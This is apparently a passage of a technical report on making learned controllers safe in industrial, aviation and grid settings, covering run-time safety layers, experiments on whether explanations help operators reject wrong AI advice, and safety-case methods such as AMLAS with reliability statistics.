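*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety filter for industrial plants in which one parameter sets how early the filter intervenes. It also offers a learned approximation for plants that need very fast responses, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. A buyer should find out which version the supplier will install.

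### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out the components of a safety layer. It is meant for unmanned aircraft but may also suit aspects of crewed ones. Four trusted components surround the unproven function, which may be a neural network. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function acts as the backup, and a switch connects either the recovery function or the unproven function to the aircraft.

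ASTM distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which recovery begins, like the 5.0 m and 4.5 m levels in the tank. The designer must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. The trusted components may use only data that is already trusted or that the input manager has checked for range and consistency. This requirement addresses the faulty level estimate, but a wrong but plausible value could still pass the checks.

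The designer must also determine the system's coverage, the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. The system must not operate outside those conditions. For instance, if frost can jam the tank's valve open, the layer does not cover freezing weather.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the thinking behind this edition, state that the trusted components need the same level of assurance as the function they guard. A layer around a flight-critical network therefore requires the most rigorous development process, but developers save effort by applying that process to a few simple components instead of the network.

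The 2021 edition appears to be current. ASTM lists it as active, and the Japanese Standards Association's index of ASTM's 2026 volume includes it. Practical experience with learned flight controllers is harder to find. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, examined run-time assurance among other techniques and described continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

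The best-known aircraft system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against human error. It predicts whether an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is good evidence that a simple backup can work in service, but a neural network may make different mistakes from a pilot.

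### Needless interventions

The developers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and only third to prevent collisions. Their reason was practical. One pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

To determine when an automatic recovery was necessary, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The team decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed.

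The right balance between missed and unnecessary interventions depends on the plant. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening the door unnecessarily. They suggest comparing safety layers by how often they activate, how much they change the controller's action, how close to the limit they act and how large a safe region they leave. ASTM recommends that the designer specify an acceptable false alarm rate.

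Frequent switching is another problem. If the tank's valve closes at 4.4 m and reopens as soon as the reading drops to 4.39 m, it may open and close all day and wear out. The engineers could keep it closed until the reading falls below 4.0 m, although that further limits what the learned controller can do.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system of neural networks that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Operators found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly.

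Every five minutes, the networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions it has low confidence in and picks the most efficient one that meets the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over smoothly. This resembles Simplex, though Gamble and Gao do not describe a proof that the rules can recover from every state the AI might reach. They also do not report whether the local check uses separate sensors, so, like the load-flow calculation, it may rely on the same faulty reading as the network it checks.

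Google reported an efficiency improvement of 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent after nine months, compared with past performance. Its engineers had confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the networks are deployed across Google's global fleet and have cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. However, it counts from 2016, when people still carried out the AI's recommendations, so the figure does not measure the effect of direct control.

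### A distillation column run by reinforcement learning

The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and chemical company JSR tested a learned controller on a more hazardous process. According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller, trained by reinforcement learning, ran a distillation column for 35 days in January and February 2022. It had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, as Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports.

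Engineers trained the policy on a simulator and compared its actions with plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand. When the policy took control, fixed rules limited its actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active. (An interlock blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold.) Operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

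The policy ran for the full 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. The plant passed to a new company, ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the system in 2023 after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to an ENEOS manager quoted in a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored.

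These are the supplier's and customer's own accounts, and they don't report how often the fixed rules or interlocks intervened. Yokogawa claimed in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but its *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that entered service in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the evidence that the model can cope with changes to the plant is weaker than Yokogawa suggested.

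Even a perfect record would provide little evidence about rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, 840 hours without one shows with 95 per cent confidence only that they happen less than once every 280 hours on average. Four years of continuous operation without a failure would raise that figure to about 12,000 hours. The case for safety therefore has to rest mainly on the interlocks, which is consistent with the ENEOS manager's principle that the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

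### What a safety layer leaves unexplained

Each of a safety layer's interventions can be explained with perfect fidelity, because the rule given as the explanation is the one that computed the change. In the tank, the record might show that the level was 4.8 m, the learned controller requested 0.07 cubic metres per second, and the filter allowed 0.04 because of the condition on h. An investigator can repeat the calculation.

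With the safety layer in place, there is little need to understand the neural network to determine whether the tank will overflow, provided that the measurements and the model of the plant are sound.

But the layer checks only the limits someone has written down. The learned controller could swing the level between 1 m and 4 m all day, disrupting the process downstream, and the layer would never intervene. A learned grid controller could relieve every overload with switching actions that leave no spare capacity for the next fault. If no limit covers spare capacity, the layer would approve each action.

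Engineers also can't tell from the record of an intervention why the network made the request. Fifty interventions in one night would show them that something is wrong near the limit, but they would still have to find the cause. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

Experience at the distillation column supports this view. When engineers found the policy's behaviour hard to explain, they sent it back for more training, even though the interlocks would have protected the plant. During the 35-day test, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could not tell from the interlocks whether those moves were ingenious or mistaken. Yokogawa reports that the operators now feel comfortable with the AI, but this does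 not establish that they would recognise a bad decision within the interlocks' limits.

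## Testing whether explanations help the people at the controls

An explanation is meant to help operators, such as those at the distillation column, tell an ingenious action from a mistaken one. But even an explanation with perfect fidelity may leave their decisions unchanged or make them worse, so the operating organisation has to test it on the operators who will use it. The test must include some wrong advice, because an operator who accepts all advice will appear to perform perfectly if the advice is always right.

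### Two acceptance rates

As in the grid company's requirement on wrong advice, the tester has to measure separately how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because a single acceptance rate mixes the two.

In a hypothetical example, a neural network's switching advice is correct 90 per cent of the time. Rejecting the advice leads to the correct outcome only when the advice is wrong. Without explanations, operators accept 95 per cent of correct advice and 70 per cent of wrong advice. With explanations, those rates rise to 98 and 85 per cent. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 recommendations.

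| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 900) | 855 | 882 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 100) | 30 | 15 |
| Right outcomes | 885 | 897 |
| Right advice rejected | 45 | 18 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70 | 85 |

With explanations, the share of correct outcomes rises from 88.5 to 89.7 per cent, but operators catch 15 per cent of the network's errors instead of 30. The whole gain comes from operators overriding good advice less often. Both results are below the 90 per cent that the network would achieve if nobody checked it.

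Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people accepted, rose from 70 to 85 per cent. Under-reliance, the share of correct advice that they rejected, fell from 5 to 2 per cent.

The network gives nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so operators improve on it only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one. In the example, the ratio is 6 without explanations (30/5) and 7.5 with them (15/2). A more reliable network requires a higher ratio, which must exceed 19 if 95 per cent of the advice is right.

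Counting outcomes also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. On a grid, a bad switching action may black out a district, while rejecting a good one may only delay the remedy. In the example, explanations lead operators to reject 27 fewer good actions but accept 15 more bad ones. If accepting a bad action does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (27/15), the explanations have made the grid less safe, even though operators made fewer mistakes overall.

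Measuring over-reliance requires many wrong recommendations. Suppose that explanations reduce the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch from 30 to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, a tester needs about 120 wrong recommendations with explanations and another 120 without, assuming that the operators' judgements are independent.

### Intensive-care doctors

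In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or those doses with an explanation that ranked the patient data by importance.

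Without an explanation, the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors prescribed unaided. With an explanation, the average shift was 85 ml per hour. For the other drug, the average shift was the same with and without the explanation. The AI's suggestions influenced what doctors prescribed, but explaining them did not increase that influence.

There is no agreed right dose for such patients, so the experiment could not show whether the advice improved the prescriptions. An explanation that does not change how much the advice influences doctors on average might still help them follow good advice and resist bad advice. To detect that, researchers would need to include advice they know is wrong.

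*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and displayed four kinds of explanation with it. Doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

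The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe doses and 29 per cent of the safe ones. (The paper's headline figure of 92 per cent also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion on an unsafe dose.) The result is encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time limit, and a third of the advice was unsafe. If an adviser were wrong only one time in ten and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about three safe doses for every unsafe one. Rejecting good advice would matter less here than on a power grid where operators have only minutes to act, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose can prescribe another.

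Professionals do much worse in some other settings. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a wildly wrong dose is easier to recognise than a plausible misdiagnosis. A test with only glaring errors will therefore make operators look more vigilant than they are.

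The explanations may have contributed little to the doctors' success. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of them, recorded 37 per cent more fixations on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones. But the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, and they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor to investigate. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from their own knowledge.

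All the advice in the experiment came with explanations, so the experiment can't show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have stopped without explanations. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) has a similar gap because it tested a version without explanations on lay participants but not on dermatology specialists. Professionals are hard to recruit, which gives researchers a reason to leave out the comparison a buyer needs most.

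### Air traffic controllers

The European air traffic research programme SESAR funded two projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, that tested explanations on air traffic controllers. For MAHALO, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). In each simulation, two aircraft were on course to collide and an AI proposed a new heading for one of them.

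The advice followed either the individual's habits, the group's habits or a calculated optimum. The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also stated in words how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The amount of information had no significant overall effect on acceptance, agreement, workload or response time, though responses tended to be less favourable with the fuller displays. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made it easier to see when the planned separation differed from the one a person preferred. In one scenario with the fullest display, people whose usual separation was close to the calculated optimum typically left it unchanged, while the others changed the separation by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

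This counts as a failure only if explanations are meant to increase acceptance. Westin and colleagues argue that they should help people make an informed decision, which may be to refuse the advice. But their experiment varied how well the advice matched people's preferences, not whether it was safe, so it can't show whether the fuller displays would have helped anyone notice a dangerous heading.

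Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew on the project to write design guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They conclude that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". That is little help to an operator, who has to decide whether the system is doing the right thing. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend adapting advice to personal preferences where appropriate, which tends to make operators more willing to accept it. Operators could also become more willing to accept wrong advice, because they are less likely to check a recommendation that matches what they were about to do.

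The ARTIMATION project compared three displays of routes proposed by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested the displays on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and ten students near the end of their training, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. The plain display gave the routes and the instructions to issue. A heat map added colours for the safe and conflicting routes the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step and the last moment it would still work.

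All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it for future use. Participants worried that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen and that the storyboard could distract them from other traffic.

### Why liking an explanation is a poor measure of its use

A later paper from ARTIMATION is more favourable to the heat map. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) report that it lowered mental workload, as measured from brain activity, and made both experts and students more willing to use the AI. The 21 participants appear to be the same as those in the paper by Hurter and colleagues, yet in that paper the average rating for "I would like to use this tool in the future" was 3.22 out of 5 for the plain display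 and 2.23 for the heat map. In any case, measuring workload and willingness to use the tool does not show whether a participant would have rejected a dangerous route.

The experiment with intensive-care doctors provides more direct evidence against judging explanations by users' opinions. Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between a doctor's rating and how closely that doctor followed the explained advice.

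People may also like an explanation because it matches what they already believe. In the interview study *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". An operator who judges explanations this way will also be satisfied when the model makes the same mistake as the operator.

A rise in trust scores is also weak evidence that an explanation works. EASA treats explanation as only one contributor to trust, and the experiments support this. Some participants in ARTIMATION said they would need training on the algorithm before they could trust it, and the intensive-care doctors rated evidence from randomised trials as more important to their use of an AI than observational evidence. If operators' trust rises after a supplier adds explanations, the cause may instead be training or a month in which the system gave good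 advice.

### Industrial and grid control rooms

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a plant operator's work, which used a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants were split into two groups. One dealt with alarms using on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI that identified the likely fault and recommended a procedure and specific control values.

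The group with the AI reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, had fewer alarms, followed the procedures more accurately and reported less workload. But the final consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups, and the group without the AI scored higher on overall performance. When many alarms sounded at once, participants with the AI had trouble recovering the plant and following the AI's recommendations precisely.

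The results are hard to interpret. The paper first defines overall performance by recovery time, which was better in the AI group, and later by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. According to the abstract, the AI increased situational awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), but the detailed results report lower awareness in the AI group. If the detailed results are right, the AI made the task easier but left people with a poorer understanding of the plant, which would be a serious problem if the AI then failed.

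One group had an AI and the other did not, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of explanations. Participants who rated the AI as more explainable also tended to have better situational awareness, but this may be because people who already understood the plant found the AI easier to follow.

There is less evidence for grid operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy" and names GridOptions as one of the first such tools in use. The tool offers several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the operator in full control. Offering several plans might reduce over-reliance, because the operator has to compare them instead of accepting a single one, but a hurried operator could just as easily take the first plan on the list. A grid company would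 have to test which happens.

### The combined evidence on people working with AI

Individual experiments with a few dozen professionals can miss modest effects. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

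How well people could do the task without help mattered much more. In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people were 81 per cent accurate, and the two together reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

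That is awkward for a grid company that buys an opaque network because it performs better than the alternatives. If the network also outperforms the operators, they are in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. They need information the network lacks, such as the result of an independent calculation or what they learn by telephoning the substation.

The newest evidence is somewhat more favorable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation.

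Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Their checks of the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage. A larger gain over people alone also does not rule out over-reliance, because when the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will improve their average score, as in the invented example. The review also excludes simple predictive models, so its findings apply more to advisers built on language models than to a network that ranks switching actions.

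In the 2026 review, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, including the comparison with whichever performed better alone. On the grid, the network might search thousands of breaker combinations while the operator checks the best few against conditions the network has no data on, such as a maintenance crew on a line. This evidence is also exploratory, but it suggests that the grid company should test different ways of sharing the task as well as different explanations.

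### Time pressure and loss of skill

Explanations take time to read and draw the operator's attention away from the plant. Most of the air traffic controllers in ARTIMATION said they would need more time to analyse and check the explained proposals, which could increase their workload. Cocchioni and colleagues observe that when time is short, people generally want any workable solution, and that the resulting separation between the aircraft would be enough information.

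Some designers therefore keep detailed explanations out of routine operations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent whose users can replay each conflict and see why the agent chose its strategy. The designers intend this view for training and later review, because it would impose "unnecessary cognitive burden" during a shift. This approach is sensible if training with the detailed view helps operators recognise bad advice later, when they see only the recommendation. Researchers could test this by training half the operators with the detailed view and comparing how many errors each half catches in the simulator a month later.

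Operators who accept advice for years may also lose the skill to judge it. ARTIMATION participants feared that relying on the tool would reduce their vigilance and erode their skills, and two warned that trainees who used it too early might copy its strategies before developing their own. They gave these opinions in a debriefing after a session of about two hours, which was too short to measure any loss. The estimates in the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues don't cover long-term effects on learning or skill either.

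Lost skill matters most when the safety layer disconnects the network and the operator has to take over. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people encounter an algorithm repeatedly. The grid company could start with a simpler test, in which operators relieve simulated overloads without the network before it enters service and again every six months. It could compare their results with those from a control room that does not yet have the network. If unaided performance declined only where operators had the network, the company could schedule regular practice without it.

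### Showing uncertainty or consequences instead

A defender of explanations could reply that these experiments tested the wrong information. Operators may have less use for an account of how the model works than for a warning that the model is unsure or a forecast of what the action will do. There is good reason to expect such information to help, because whether to accept a switching action depends on its effect on the grid, which operators must work out for themselves if they are given only a ranking of meter readings.

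Displays of confidence made no significant difference on average in the 2024 review, though the displays varied in quality. A display that met the grid company's requirement for confidence percentages might do better, but the review gives no reason to assume so.

The evidence is more mixed for explanations that describe the consequences of an action rather than the model. MAHALO's fullest display stated how far apart the aircraft would pass. It did not improve responses overall, but people apparently used it as intended, to compare the advice with their own standards. In the simulated ward, one of the explanations was the AI's prediction of how a change in dose would affect the patient's risk of death. The doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

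The doctors believed that this prediction came from the same adviser as the dose. A model that recommends a harmful dose may also predict that the patient will benefit from it. A load-flow calculation does not use the neural network's learned parameters, so its results can contradict the neural network's. Showing consequences therefore seems most promising where a separate, trusted method calculates them, but none of these experiments tested such a display with advice known to be wrong.

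### A test for the grid company

The grid company can run that experiment in its training simulator. Its operators would deal with similar overloads using four displays: the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with an explanation of the neural network, a confidence figure, or an automatic load-flow result. Each operator should use all four, in an order that varies between operators, so that practice and fatigue do not favour one display. The company should also record how well the operators and the neural network each perform alone.

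Engineers who did not design the displays should decide beforehand which recommendations are wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that the simulated ward's researchers similarly tried out their cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels. The wrong recommendations should include subtle errors, obvious errors and the faulty-meter cases from the company's requirement. Other alarms should sound during the test, and the time limit should match the one in the real control room.

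To test whether operators use the content of the explanations, the company could add a display that pairs the recommendation with an explanation from a different overload. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which poor explanations increased the influence of advice as much as good ones did. If the grid operators accept advice just as readily with a mismatched explanation, they are being reassured by the presence of an explanation rather than its content, and the company should remove the explanations from the screen.

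The company should also decide before the test what results would justify keeping an explanation. It might require that operators accept wrong advice less often with the explanation than with the plain recommendation, and that any increase in how often they reject right advice stays within a set limit. The limit should reflect how much worse a blackout would be than a delay in relieving the line. Without a rule set in advance, a supplier could point to whichever result improved, and operators might get a display that makes them miss more errors, for which they may later be blamed.

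## Assembling the case that the system may be used

The grid company may by now have a load-flow check, simulator results, fidelity tests and a trial with its operators. None of these alone is enough to justify putting the neural network into service. Companies in many safety-critical industries combine such material in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and environment.

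A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. One claim might be that operators have time to refuse a bad recommendation. The evidence could be the times recorded in the simulator trial. The argument gives the reasons those times support the claim, such as that the trial used ordinary shift staff and a realistic number of alarms. The argument is easy to leave out, since a folder of test reports looks complete without it. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, in which a broad claim at the top splits into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly.

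### Two engineering cultures

Safety cases are older than modern machine learning, and the people who build learned models rarely write them. The National Academies found that safety engineers and machine learning developers have "different methods, standards, and cultures" and little contact with each other. Safety engineers examine each possible harm separately, while machine learning developers train a model to reduce its total error on a data set, and that total may hide the errors that matter most. A model that gives bad advice on 2 per cent of overloads may fail at scattered points across the grid or only at the substation that supplies a hospital.

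Machine learning researchers tend to value general-purpose models that cope with many environments, whereas a safety case depends on stating the environment in advance. According to the National Academies, developers have already put systems into public use without ensuring the properties that keep people safe.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is meant for safety engineers and machine learning developers. Each of its six stages produces part of the safety argument along with the engineering work. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several stages with a car that must detect pedestrians.

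1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. The car's component might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate this into quantities they can measure in the model, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
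3. **Data management.** They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6 per cent).
4. **Model learning.** Developers train the model, record the reasons for their choices and test the result on the internal test data.
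5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model against each requirement, or prove that it meets it, using data the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the full system, plan for the errors they expect and monitor the assumptions made during development. If the pedestrian detector was developed for daylight, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

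*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, gives an idea of the work involved. It reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

The second stage is the hardest to carry out from the guidance alone. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) acknowledges that AMLAS does not explain in detail how to write good requirements for a learned component. A pedestrian is as hard to define in a requirement as in a proof, and people label training data inconsistently. In one experiment the paper cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. The grid company has an easier task, because "no line above its rating" is already a measurable requirement.

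AMLAS makes interpretability a safety requirement only where it has a clear link to a safety outcome. The grid company could therefore include a display of the meters behind each recommendation if it helps operators catch bad advice. If the simulator trial finds no such benefit, the display may still be useful to engineers, but the company can't count it as protection against operators accepting bad advice.

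AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning on a fixed set of data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to policies that learn by trial and error, where the third and fourth stages overlap. Developers choose the reward function while building the model, but that choice affects which states the policy visits and therefore what data it learns from. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that organisations have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. This suggests that the method is practical, but it is not evidence that systems approved with it have fewer accidents.

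AMLAS covers only the learned component. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products such as self-driving cars, extends the safety case to the whole product. It also encourages developers to use evidence from operation, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) note in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. A car's record on the road can reveal problems that its designers never thought to test for, but as with the distillation column, a clean record provides little evidence about rare failures.

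### Why failure-free hours cannot carry the case

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in ten million hours, the company would need about 30 million hours of operation without a failure. That is about 3,400 years in one control room, or 68 years in 50 control rooms. The target is still reasonable, because 50 control rooms would run for 13 million hours in 30 years, and a system that just met it would be expected to fail about once in that time.

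Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. To see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for an average of 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the remaining faults are the ones that appear least often.

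Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testers may be able to collect enough cases if a system receives inputs rarely and can be run much faster than real time. The neural network for the overloaded line might seem to qualify. If it gives advice once an hour and each simulated case takes a tenth of a second, the company could run 30 million cases in 35 days.

In the comparison with the decision tree, the network failed to relieve 40 of the 2,000 simulated overloads. At that rate, the first failure would appear after about five seconds. The claim about ten million hours can therefore only be true of the network, the load-flow check and the operator together, and a test of all three cannot run faster than the operator works. One person would need about 400 years without a break to make thirty million decisions of seven minutes each.

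### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, so it seems reasonable to combine test results with other evidence. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much this helps, using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. With no useful prior belief, an assessor who has seen *t* hours without failure should give even odds that the system will survive another *t* hours. An assessor who expects a million more hours without failure after testing for only 1,000 must have been almost as confident before the test began.

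A supplier's record does not justify that belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, this probability is 6/7, leaving a 14 per cent chance that the new product misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

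More recently, researchers have tried to make the prior belief easier to defend. An assessor may be able to justify a statement such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses", but not a complete probability distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every distribution that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

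For example, suppose the assessor wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The most pessimistic distribution puts the 80 per cent at exactly one failure in 10,000 and the other 20 per cent just above one in 1,000. After *n* uses without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95 per cent after about 1,730 uses, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/*T* rule. The prior belief saves a good deal of testing, but not enough for thousands of hours to replace millions.

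Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a car that has driven safely in winter and now faces summer conditions. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, and more winter driving would hardly raise it further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have also linked such calculations to staged deployment, in which a developer starts with limited use and expands it as safe operation accumulates. The grid company could similarly start with one control room.

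Most of the confidence in a very safe system must therefore come from reasons to expect safety, such as known physics, a simple safety layer or a proof about the deployed controller. A safety case has to set out those reasons so that others can challenge them.

### The case for the overloaded line

Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing a system with an existing one as one way to decide how much risk is acceptable. The company's top claim could be that the network, used as an adviser on this grid, makes a blackout no more likely than the present procedure does. Four narrower claims support it.

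| Claim | Main evidence | Does it rest on explanation? | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A load-flow calculation checks every recommended action before the operator can accept it | Tests that the software blocks unchecked actions; past calculations compared with measured flows | No | The same faulty meter misleads the network and the calculation; a line trips in the moments after switching |
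| The operator can refuse the action, and refuses bad advice | Simulator trial with advice known to be wrong; drills without the network | Partly | Operators accept more than 10 per cent of wrong advice, or can no longer relieve an overload unaided |
| The inputs lie in the operating domain | Tests of the input monitor with abnormal readings and unusual combinations | No | The monitor gives no warning in a state unlike those tested, for example after the company builds a new line |
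| The company monitors performance and acts on a decline | Predicted flow compared with measured flow after each switching; a named engineer who can withdraw the network | Only for finding the cause of a decline | Errors increase for weeks before anyone withdraws the network |

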